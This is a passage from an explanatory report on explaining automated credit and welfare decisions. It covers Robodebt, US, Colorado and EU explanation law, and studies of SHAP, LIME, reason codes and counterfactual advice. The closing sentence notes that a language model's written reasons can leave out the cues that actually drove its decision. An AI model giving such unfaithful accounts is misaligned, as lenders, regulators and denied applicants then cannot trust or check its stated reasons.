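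By then it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it, according to the Federal Court's 2021 judgment approving a class action settlement. Under that settlement, the government paid A$112 million in compensation, including legal costs, on top of refunds and cancelled debts. Members of the class action later challenged the settlement in light of new evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

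Much of the new evidence came from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, whose July 2023 report called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way did not comply with the law, and that the proposal put to cabinet was misleading on this point. It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts.

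Of these cases, Robodebt is the strongest evidence that a readable model can still be unsafe. Its calculation could be understood without extracting rules or interpreting weights. Even if a verifier had proved that the computer divided every income by 26 correctly, the debts would still have been unlawful. The scheme failed because officials relied on a false assumption about income, placed the burden of proof on people who often could not meet it, and carried on after others had pointed out the error.

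The pneumonia study and Robodebt call for different checks. Reading the rule revealed the asthma problem, which accuracy tests could not do because no outcomes existed for the relevant patients. With Robodebt, officials could have compared averaged debts with payslips for a sample of people and measured how often the rule was wrong. Reading the rule was enough to find the fault, but that protected nobody while the people in charge did not have to act on it.

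Legibility still helped recipients, lawyers and the tribunal say precisely what was wrong, which would have been harder if a neural network had produced the same debts. The Royal Commission recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to have those decisions reviewed, and let independent experts examine their rules and algorithms.

### A student lender's model and its automatic denials

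In July 2025, the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company, in a case that involved both a statistical model and a simple rule. According to the attorney general, the model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The rule automatically denied some applicants because of their immigration status. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its model properly for unfair results.

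The company settled these allegations without a court ruling on them. If they are right, both problems involved inputs with plain names. A reader could have questioned the immigration rule immediately. The college default rate looks more reasonable, since it might well help predict repayment. Finding out whom it disadvantaged would require data on applicants as well as a readable model.

### Failures that leave no record

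Each of these cases came to light because someone could check the model's output against other information. Doctors knew that asthma is dangerous, Houston's teachers knew their own classrooms, the couples could compare two credit limits, and some welfare recipients still had their payslips. An applicant denied by a single lender usually has nothing to check the decision against.

Case reports leave out failures that nobody could see. The chest-pain pattern was in the pneumonia data for about twenty years before a readable model revealed it. If the hospitals had used the network, a patient sent home because of that pattern might have seemed merely unlucky. Readable rules may appear in the record more often partly because their faults are easier to describe to a journalist or prove to a court. Models of either kind that work well rarely attract an inquiry. Counting known scandals therefore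 can't show whether networks or rules fail more often.

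## What the law requires when a machine denies credit

Several laws require lenders to state their reasons for denying credit, so that applicants have something they can check. None bans neural networks or requires rule-based models. The laws differ in what counts as a reason, which largely determines whether a lender can use a model that nobody can interpret.

### Federal law in the United States

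The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex or age. Since it was amended in 1976, it has also required them to give reasons when they deny credit, close an account, worsen its terms or refuse to raise a credit limit. Congress expected that lenders who had to explain themselves would discriminate less. Applicants could also use the reasons to improve their credit or to correct a lender's mistake.

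Under Regulation B, issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, a lender's stated reasons for denying credit must be specific and must be the principal ones. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the CFPB's official commentary on this part of the regulation, they must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant.

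Suppose a lender's model scores late payments, debt and length of credit history, and all three were principal reasons for denying an applicant. The lender could try several wordings in its adverse action notice:

| Reason in the notice | Acceptable? |
|---|---|
| The applicant did not meet our standards | No, because it names no factor |
| The applicant's score was too low | No, because it names no factor |
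| Late payments | No, because it leaves out two principal reasons |
| Insufficient income, the closest item on a standard form | No, because the model did not score income |
| Late payments, level of debt, length of credit history | Yes |

The last wording is acceptable, although it explains little, because a lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the commentary allows "length of residence" in place of "too short a period of residence". Under the "2 of 3" credit rule, the lender could leave out both the two-year threshold and the fact that any two of the three problems lead to a denial. An applicant with all three might pay off the debt and apply again, not knowing that the other two are still enough for a denial.

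A lender must name a factor that was a real reason for the denial, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary's example is the age of the applicant's car.

Federal law requires a lender to name the inputs that mattered most in a denial, while a rule also specifies how those inputs combine. A lender could convert its network into a perfect set of rules without having to disclose them.

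Even some readable models are hard to explain with a short list of reasons. The regulation sets no maximum number of reasons, but the commentary says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Under the rule "deny if an odd number of these ten facts hold", all ten facts matter equally to every decision, so any list of four would be arbitrary.

The commentary lets lenders choose among methods for selecting the reasons for a denial. Its two examples compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average, which suits a scorecard or an additive model because each input has its own points. A network has no separate score for each input, so the lender first has to find a way to divide its output among the inputs.

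A lender that uses a neural network does not always have to explain the network when it denies credit. If the lender uses several methods, the reasons it gives must come from the stage that the applicant failed. For example, if the network approves an applicant but a fixed rule then denies everyone who has declared bankruptcy, the notice must name the bankruptcy, not the network's reasoning.

When a lender relies on a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires it to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, in order of their effect. The lender must list a fifth if the number of recent inquiries about the applicant is one of the factors. These factors explain the score, which may be only one of the lender's inputs, so they do not replace the reasons that ECOA requires. Mentioning that the lender consulted a credit report is also not enough. If overdue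 debts in the report led to the denial, the notice must name them.

### Two circulars on complex models

In May 2022 the CFPB applied these requirements to machine learning in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (Circular 2022-03). It concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that a lender cannot defend itself by saying it does not understand its own model.

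The CFPB noted in a footnote that surrogates and other after-the-fact explanations only approximate the model. It said that lenders must be able to validate these explanations, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

A fidelity score only measures how often the surrogate model's answers match the network's, so a high score would not validate the reasons in a notice. The lender needs other evidence of which inputs mattered to the network. It could lower an applicant's debt in the data, run the network again and see whether the decision changes. This gives direct evidence about the network, but the lender must still decide which changes to try and how to turn the results into a short list of principal reasons.

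In a second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB warned lenders against giving vague reasons by ticking the nearest item on its sample form. If a model denies someone credit because of their profession, giving the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably be unlawful, even if the lender sees profession as a guide to future income. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" would probably be too broad, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or the goods.

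These examples show how specific a label for part of a network has to be. A researcher might find a neuron that responds to several kinds of spending and call it "shopping habits". That label could describe the neuron fairly and still be too vague for a notice.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The circulars were statements of policy and imposed no legal requirements themselves. The act, Regulation B and the official commentary remained in force, and they still require accurate and specific reasons, with no exception for complicated technology.

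Lenders no longer have the agency's explicit view of how those requirements apply to black-box models. The commentary requires the reasons to be accurate but, unlike the footnote, doesn't address validating approximations. A lender could now more easily argue that a widely used explanation method is good enough without further testing, though a court could still reject that argument if the reasons turned out to be wrong.

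The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026. The amendments came from a November 2025 proposal about which discrimination claims the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows, what counts as discouraging applicants, and special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. The proposal included no changes to the rules on giving applicants reasons for a denial.

### Colorado's new law

Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI systems in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk notes that the new act drops the earlier requirements for risk-management programmes and impact assessments and focuses on transparency.

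Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions made from 1 January 2027 about lending, jobs, housing, insurance and other important services. It applies if an automated system's output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor in it. After an unfavourable decision, the lender has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also explain how to request more information about the system and the data the system used. Applicants can have incorrect data corrected and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider the decision.

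The act requires that the person who reconsiders a decision can understand the principal factors behind the system's output. It does not itself require the lender to tell the applicant the principal reasons. To protect trade secrets, the reviewer does not have to receive the source code or the model weights, but a reviewer would learn little from the weights anyway.

A lender that sends a federal notice can use it for Colorado too, if the notice also meets the state's requirements. It must describe the role of the automated system, so a list of three factors alone would not be enough.

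The act leaves much of the detail to the state's attorney general. The first full draft of the rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), appeared in August and went further than the act. Companies would have to give specific principal reasons, and citing internal policies would not be enough. A company that inferred something about a person, such as their social class from their job history and address, would have to disclose the inference and the data behind it.

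The law firm Fisher Phillips concludes that a company does not comply with this draft if it cannot give the principal reasons for an unfavourable result. It advises employers that they could not use a tool for Colorado employment decisions if the vendor cannot supply those reasons. The same logic would apply to a lender that buys a credit model.

But one of the draft's examples would make it easy to comply while using an opaque model. In it, a landlord doubles a tenant's deposit because a system predicted property damage and gave the tenant a risk score of 82 out of 100. The landlord's notice may give that score as the principal reason if it also names the data behind the score, here rental history and a credit score. The landlord doesn't have to know which of these mattered more or how the system combined them. A lender could not rely on this example alone, because federal law does not accept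 a low score as a reason.

The attorney general's office issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw (2026) gives the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Under the revised draft, if a person reviews a system's output and makes a decision consistent with it, the output counts as having influenced the decision unless the company shows otherwise. Crenshaw objects that this also covers decisions by careful reviewers who reach the same conclusion independently. The Chamber also opposes giving consumers their scores on request, arguing that competitors or fraudsters could work out the model from enough of them.

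Crenshaw also asks the state to exempt tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as "if-then" cut-off rules, because they exercise no discretion. This exemption would encourage lenders to replace neural networks with symbolic models. But lenders would also no longer have to explain some models that are easy to explain, and a scheme like Australia's Robodebt might be exempt.

According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office must adopt the required rules before the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Crenshaw expected the final rules only shortly before that date and asked for at least another year to comply. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and companies usually get 60 days to correct a violation before any enforcement action.

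*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the AI company xAI challenged the earlier law in court in April 2026 and that enforcement is suspended. It is unclear how much this affects the new act, since the act replaces the provisions that xAI challenged.

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. They apply to larger businesses, and only if a system makes a significant decision without real human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Consumers can ask how the system processed their information, including the parameters and the output. A list of three scorecard points would be informative, but a list of millions of neural network weights would be useless to them.

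### The right to an explanation in the European Union

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that significantly affects them, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

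Credit scoring often involves two companies, which made it unclear who had to explain what. A credit agency could say that it only calculated a score, and the bank could say that it only received one. In December 2023 the EU's highest court resolved this in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender or other company relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to enter a contract.

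The same court explained what "meaningful information" requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had found that she could not afford it. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it sent her implied very good credit, which contradicted that assessment.

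An Austrian court asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert wanted the woman to receive:

- the personal data that the agency had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

This is close to a complete scorecard and would have let her calculate the score herself. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated in the same way during the six months before and after hers, so she could check that it had told the truth.

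The EU court did not adopt this list. It held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must let them see which of their data the company used. The company must provide this explanation even if its model is complicated.

The court also held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. This rules out handing over a weight matrix, and it would also rule out many symbolic models as explanations. For example, NeuroRule's heart disease rules, with 132 conditions, describe every step of a decision, but few patients could follow them. The judgment therefore supports short models rather than symbolic models in general.

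The court did not decide whether a short, simple formula would be enough. A scorecard with three whole numbers seems to meet both tests, since it is concise and is the procedure the lender actually applied. The lender could print the scorecard in the letter, without the separate explanation that a network requires.

However, the court also suggested that in a case like this one, it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result, which does not require a readable model. A lender using the "2 of 3" rule could tell an applicant with all three problems that they would have been approved with no late payment and with debt below 40% of income. A lender with a network could make the same kind of statement by changing those two facts and rerunning the network.

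The court did not ask for the smallest change that would reverse a decision, which can be very hard to find for a neural network. A lender can test a few plausible changes in seconds, but it may miss a more useful one, such as a change to a single fact that would have reversed the decision.

Companies cannot refuse an explanation just because they call their formula a trade secret. If they think the information would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, they must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian law generally denied access in such cases, but the EU court held that the GDPR does not allow this.

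Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. The right covers significant decisions that a company bases on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The company must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also applies when a person makes the final decision using the system's output.

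It is less clear when people can start using this right. The act originally set the date at 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the sections that define and regulate high-risk systems. For credit scoring, those sections would then apply by December 2027 at the latest. Article 86 is not in those sections but uses their definition, so if they are postponed, one could argue that the right has no effect until they apply.

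### Can a lender comply with an opaque model?

Each of the main laws has a lenient reading that an opaque model can satisfy and a stricter one that favours a readable model:

| Law | Lenient reading | Stricter reading |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | Name the inputs that a reasonable method ranks highest | Show that the list is accurate and complete for each denial |
| Colorado's August draft | Give the score and the data behind it | Give the principal reasons behind the score |
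| GDPR | Say which changes to the data would have altered the result | Describe the procedure that the model actually followed |

The ECOA commentary gives some support to the lenient reading. One of its two example methods compares the applicant with people who barely passed, and the other with all applicants. These comparisons can produce different lists for the same person, so the CFPB evidently did not think that every denial has exactly one correct list. But the commentary also prohibits leaving out any principal reason. A lender that cannot tell whether its list omits one is taking a legal risk, which is greater with a network than with a scorecard.

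The stricter reading of the GDPR would be the hardest for surrogates to satisfy. An extracted decision tree describes a procedure that approximates the network, while the court referred to the procedure actually applied. If a company had to describe that procedure fully and in terms a customer understands, only a short, readable model could comply. This reading is unlikely because the court suggested telling customers how changes to their data would have changed the result, which can be true and useful without describing how the model works inside.

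Under either reading, the lender needs inputs it can name. Suppose a network reads an applicant's bank transactions directly and no one can say what it responds to. The lender could truthfully give "transaction history" as its reason, but the CFPB's examples suggest that this is too vague under federal law. A European customer told only that different transactions would have led to approval could do little with that information either. If the lender first turns the transactions into facts such as "two missed rent payments", it can at least name what the model considered, even if a network then makes the decision.

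These laws therefore put more pressure on lenders to use named inputs than readable models. Unlike Rudin's proposals, they do not require a lender to show that no equally accurate readable model exists, or even to report how accurate a readable model would be.

A notice with false reasons can look the same as one with true reasons, so an applicant usually cannot tell whether a lender has complied. Applicants could add up their own points if the lender had to publish its scorecard, but none of these laws requires that. A regulator or court has to compare the notice with the model. This takes only arithmetic if the model is a scorecard, but for a neural network the regulator or court also has to decide which test of the reasons to trust.

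## Studies of how lenders compute the reasons for a denial

A lender that has to state its principal reasons for a denial needs a way to rank them. With a scorecard, this takes only subtraction. Take an invented applicant who needs 60 points and gets 52:

| Factor | Points earned | Maximum | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 12 | 40 | 28 |
| Card use | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Length of credit history | 5 | 15 | 10 |
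| Recent enquiries | 15 | 15 | 0 |

Payment history is the main reason. Card use and length of history tie for second, and enquiries are not a reason. The lender then translates each factor into a reason code, a standard phrase for the notice, such as "recent late payments".

### Compared with whom?

Counting points lost from the maximum compares the applicant with someone who has a perfect record. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes this kind of comparison as common practice. The authors, who worked at the bank Wells Fargo, think a median applicant might be a more reasonable reference.

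The choice can change the order of the reasons even when the model is completely transparent. Suppose a lender uses the formula

risk = 3u + 2d

where u is the share of the card limit in use and d is total debt divided by yearly income. The lender approves anyone with a risk of 2.3 or less. An applicant with u = 0.8 and d = 0.9 has a risk of 4.2, and the main reason depends on the comparison:

| Reference | u and d | Due to card use | Due to debt | Main reason |
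|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all applicants | 0.3 and 0.5 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 | Card use |
| Average of those who barely passed | 0.6 and 0.2 | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 | 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 | Debt |

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender can use either reference group, so it could truthfully put either reason first. Both reasons would appear in the notice anyway when there are only two inputs, but with thirty inputs and room for about four reasons, the choice of reference group could determine whether the applicant hears about a factor at all. According to the CFPB's *Innovation spotlight*, an archived web page, the commentary's example methods date from 1982, and lenders may be unsure how to apply them to current AI models.

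Lenders can define "applicants who barely passed" in different ways, and the choice can change the main reason for a denial. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, give an example from simulated credit records. An applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards. When the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had barely passed, the delinquency was the largest reason for the applicant's worse score. When the same model was used to compare the applicant with passing applicants who had more similar delinquency histories and were using 27% of their revolving credit on average, revolving credit use became the largest reason. Missed payments do little to explain why this applicant didn't pass if the applicants who passed had missed payments too.

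### Shapley values

Each input to a weighted sum has its own term, so the total is easy to divide among the inputs. A network's output is usually harder to divide because the effect of one input depends on the others. Suppose a late payment adds 3 to a risk score, high debt adds 1, and having both adds another 2. An applicant with both problems scores 6, and a reference applicant with neither scores 0. It is unclear how much of the extra 2 to attribute to the late payment and how much to the debt.

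One solution is to start from the reference applicant, add the problems one at a time, and average over the possible orders:

| Order | Late payment adds | High debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment first | 3 | 3 |
| High debt first | 5 | 1 |
| Average | 4 | 2 |

The averages are called Shapley values, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed them in 1953 for dividing the gains of a cooperative game among its players. They always add up to the whole difference between the applicant and the reference, which is 6 here. For the first of two inputs, the formula is

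½[f(a₁, a₂) − f(r₁, a₂)] + ½[f(a₁, r₂) − f(r₁, r₂)]

where f is the model's output, a₁ and a₂ are the applicant's values, and r₁ and r₂ are the reference values. For the late payment, this gives ½(6 − 1) + ½(3 − 0) = 4.

The calculation uses only the model's outputs, so it works even if nobody can interpret the weights. But the number of combinations doubles with each input, so thirty inputs would need more than a billion runs of the model. Software such as SHAP therefore usually estimates the values.

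Shapley values don't show how the inputs combine. Under the "2 of 3" credit rule, when an applicant with all three problems is compared with one who has none, each problem gets a value of one third, because each triggers the denial in a third of the orders in which the problems can be added. A reader can't tell from these equal values that any two problems are enough for a denial.

The calculation can also create impossible applicants, because it mixes one person's values with another's. Someone who owes $8,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit is using 80% of it. If the software replaces only the balance with a reference value of $1,000, the record still shows 80% use. The model's output for such a record may mean little, since nobody like that was in its training data. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by treating balance, limit and card use as a single block.

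### From numbers to reason codes

FinRegLab, a nonprofit research group, worked with two Stanford professors to test explanation methods on lending models. The resulting study, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), describes how lenders turn such numbers into a notice. The lender first identifies the inputs that most raised an applicant's predicted risk, then matches them to reason codes. The matching is often done by computer, but someone at the lender has to decide which inputs go with which phrase.

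Grouping related inputs can change the main reason a lender gives for a denial. Suppose a model has separate inputs for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, each with a Shapley value of 2, and an input for card use with a value of 3. Card use comes first if the lender ranks each input separately, but late payments come first, with 6, if the lender adds their three values together. Blattner and Spiess point out that the more inputs a model has, the more information can be lost when the lender reduces them to four phrases.

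A reason code identifies what affected the score, which can differ from what the lender learned about the applicant's risk. Sudjianto and Burakov measure the risk information separately. In one of their illustrations, applicants who match this one on everything else have an average default risk of 10%, and adding this applicant's revolving credit raises the estimate to 20%, which multiplies the odds of default by 2.25. If payment history and recent enquiries already show most of an applicant's financial trouble, card use may add little information, even when it makes up a large share of the score. The lender must still list card use as a reason if the model relied on it.

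### Different methods, different reasons

Alternatives to SHAP include LIME and gradient methods. LIME makes slightly altered copies of an applicant's data, runs the model on them, and fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the results. This sum approximates the model's output for similar applicants. Gradient methods measure how much the output changes in response to a tiny change in each input.

These methods can rank the reasons differently even for risk = 3u + 2d. The gradients are 3 for card use and 2 for debt, so card use ranks first. Multiplying each gradient by the applicant's own value gives 2.4 and 1.8, so card use still ranks first. Shapley values measured against people who barely passed are 0.6 for card use and 1.4 for debt, so debt ranks first. All these numbers are exact, and they differ because the methods measure different things.

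*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) examines how common such disagreements are. The researchers first interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One interviewee described a loan denial where one method counted a bankruptcy towards the denial and another counted it against the denial.

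The researchers then compared six methods (LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods) on several models and data sets. They measured, for example, how many of the top inputs two methods had in common and whether both ranked them in the same order. The methods tended to disagree more on data about 1,000 German loan applicants, with 20 inputs each, than on data about criminal defendants, with seven. The disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. On the German data, the network was right 70% of the time and the logistic regression 74%. The test of 200 applicants was too small to rank the two, but it gave no evidence that the network's extra complexity made it more accurate.

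In another study, 25 researchers and practitioners looked at pairs of explanations for the same prediction and said which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons they gave were about a method's theory or publication date, and another third were based on intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky for a lender, because it favours expected reasons over surprising ones that may be true. Fourteen participants had seen explanations disagree in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, and five had no way to resolve the conflict. These 12 people are the paper's often-quoted 86% without a principled approach. The other two checked the explanations with a measure such as fidelity.

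This study shows that a lender's choice of explanation method matters, but it can't show which method is right. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. That would make the choice less important, but methods that agree can still give an incomplete list of reasons.

### Tests on credit card models

Blattner and Spiess came closer to testing whether the reasons are right. They trained models on about 313,000 records of Americans who had applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012, to predict serious payment problems within two years. The two simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, used only some of the 652 available inputs, while the two complex models, boosted trees and a larger neural network, used all of them.

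The researchers then picked 3,000 applicants with a predicted default risk above 10% and treated them as denied. Five companies ran their explanation tools on these applicants, and the researchers ran four open-source tools. Each tool had to name four inputs that led to each denial. Nobody knew the true reasons, so Blattner and Spiess used two indirect tests:

- **Lookalikes.** They found another applicant with nearly the same values for the four inputs. If those inputs explain the denial, the model should usually deny the lookalike too.
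- **Changed inputs.** They changed the four inputs, for the better where possible, and ran the model again. If the inputs matter, the predicted risk should fall.

The table shows average results for tools that used LIME and for those that used SHAP and picked the inputs that raised the risk most. A good tool has few approved lookalikes and many reversed denials.

| Tool | Lookalikes approved, complex models | Denials reversed, complex models | Lookalikes approved, logistic regression | Denials reversed, logistic regression |
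|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, inputs that raised the risk | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Four random inputs | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

The SHAP tools did well on complex models, which is evidence that lenders can sometimes get useful reasons from an opaque model. LIME did little better than chance on those models, though it reversed more denials than SHAP on the logistic regression. A weighted sum can imitate a logistic regression much more easily than it can imitate a network or a set of boosted trees.

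Small choices in a tool's design also mattered. Two other SHAP tools ranked inputs by the size of their effect, ignoring its direction, so they could cite something that had counted in the applicant's favour as a reason for denial. On the complex models, 15% of one tool's lookalikes and 24% of the other's got approval.

Passing these tests doesn't prove that a list of reasons is complete. Suppose a model denies people mainly for high debt, but a tool lists only late payments. Many lookalikes with late payments will also have high debt, so the model will deny them too and the tool will look accurate. The second test helps detect this error, and the better SHAP tools always did better than a set of closely correlated inputs. But even those tools reversed only 13% of denials on the complex models, partly because many of these applicants were far above the 10% limit and changing four of 652 inputs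 has a limited effect.

The tools also often disagreed with each other. On the complex models, pairs of the better SHAP tools shared an average of 1.8 of their four inputs, compared with 2.4 on the logistic regression. For pairs of LIME tools, the figures were 0.3 and 1.1. Grouping inputs by four broad types of loan product raises the overlap between the better SHAP tools on complex models from 1.8 to 3.1, which supports Blattner and Spiess's conclusion that much of the disagreement between good tools disappears when similar inputs are grouped. But grouping by 14 kinds of information, such as "credit utilization" or "severe delinquency", is closer to what a notice contains, and it raises the overlap only to about 2.3. The inputs selected by different tools were more strongly correlated than random pairs, so the tools may often have been identifying the same financial problem, though a notice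 that lists the wrong input could still mislead the applicant.

An applicant denied by two lenders should expect even less agreement between the two sets of reasons. When the same kind of SHAP tool was applied to the boosted trees and the larger network, the two lists for an applicant shared 30% of their inputs on average. The lists can differ without either being wrong, because each describes a different model.

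The study has other limits. The data provider required the researchers to hide the names of some inputs, so they couldn't test the step from inputs to reason codes. They also built their models with less care than a lender would, and didn't test models designed to be readable.

### "Approved if your debt were $5,000 lower"

A counterfactual reason for a denial tells an applicant what to do next by describing a change that would have led to approval. Other reasons don't necessarily do this. US law doesn't require lenders to give counterfactual reasons. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, published in the Federal Reserve's Consumer Compliance Outlook, reports that participants at a 2020 CFPB event proposed notices that suggest such changes.

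Return to the applicant with u = 0.8 and d = 0.9, and suppose this person earns $20,000 a year and owes $18,000, including $8,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit. The lender says it would have approved the application if the debt were $5,000 lower. Whether the advice works depends on how the applicant follows it:

| What the applicant does | u | d | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays $5,000 off the card from savings | 0.3 | 0.65 | 2.2 | Approve |
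| Pays $5,000 off a car loan from savings | 0.8 | 0.65 | 3.7 | Deny |
| Pays $5,000 off the card with a new personal loan | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | Deny |

The advice fails for the car loan because it doesn't say which debt to reduce, and for the personal loan because the applicant has only moved the debt. Blattner and Spiess likewise note that someone who lowers one input may change others, and that a model trained on past records can't reliably predict those side effects. The lender might also replace its model or tighten its limit before the applicant returns. Nair and colleagues add that a model's boundary between approval and denial is an estimate, so advice that brings someone just across it is unreliable.

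Blattner and Spiess also asked companies to find a path to approval within 12 months for each of the 3,000 denied applicants, ideally with no more than four changes. The companies knew which inputs could change in that time, in which direction, and by how much they typically did. These are the average results:

| Model | Applicants approved after the changes | Changes per applicant | Changes beyond anything in the data |
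|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80% | 8 | 27% |
| Small neural network | 66% | 7 | 32% |
| Boosted trees | 36% | 62 | 25% |
| Larger neural network | 27% | 137 | 43% |

The researchers simulated the approvals by entering the new values into the model, and no applicant tried to achieve them. On the larger network, the most successful tool got 73% of applicants approved, but it needed an average of 538 changes for each, too many to list in a letter. One tool got everyone approved by the logistic regression with four changes each, but 52% of those changes were larger than any 12-month change in the data.

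For most applicants, the changes two companies suggested had no inputs in common. For about a third of applicants, a company's suggested changes had nothing in common with its stated reasons for the denial. An old default, for example, may be the main reason for a denial, but the applicant can't undo it. A lender that wants to both explain a decision and give advice may therefore need two lists.

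Blattner and Spiess warn readers not to treat these results as an argument against complex models, since giving good financial advice is hard with simple ones too. The results still favour simple models for this purpose, because with fewer inputs, each has more influence and the lender has fewer side effects to consider.

### What lenders use now

Regulators' recent statements describe only roughly which models lenders use. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said that financial firms are experimenting with AI to support credit decisions (Barr, 2025, *AI and Central Banking*). He also said that decisions based on generative AI must be explainable and replicable, and that developers still struggle with both. He did not say how many lenders use neural networks, boosted trees or scorecards.

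Four of the companies in FinRegLab's older study also supplied their own lending models. The types they disclosed were combinations of decision trees or of simple linear models, and none was identified as a neural network. This is a small sample of technology vendors, but it suggests that the difficulty of explaining credit decisions comes at least as much from large collections of trees as from weight matrices.

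US officials emphasize different aspects of AI in lending. In July 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top bank regulator, argued that AI can expand access to credit and that banks should choose their own uses for it, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman*. In November, the Federal Reserve warned that records of rent and employment can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). "Rental history" would be a clear reason code, but a clearly named input can still be unfair, as with the college default rates in the Massachusetts case. PYMNTS also reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another bank regulator, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI.

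A lender could also have a language model assess an application and write the reasons for a denial. But the model's written reasoning can omit the cues that led to its answer, so the lender would still have to test the written reasons against the model's decisions.
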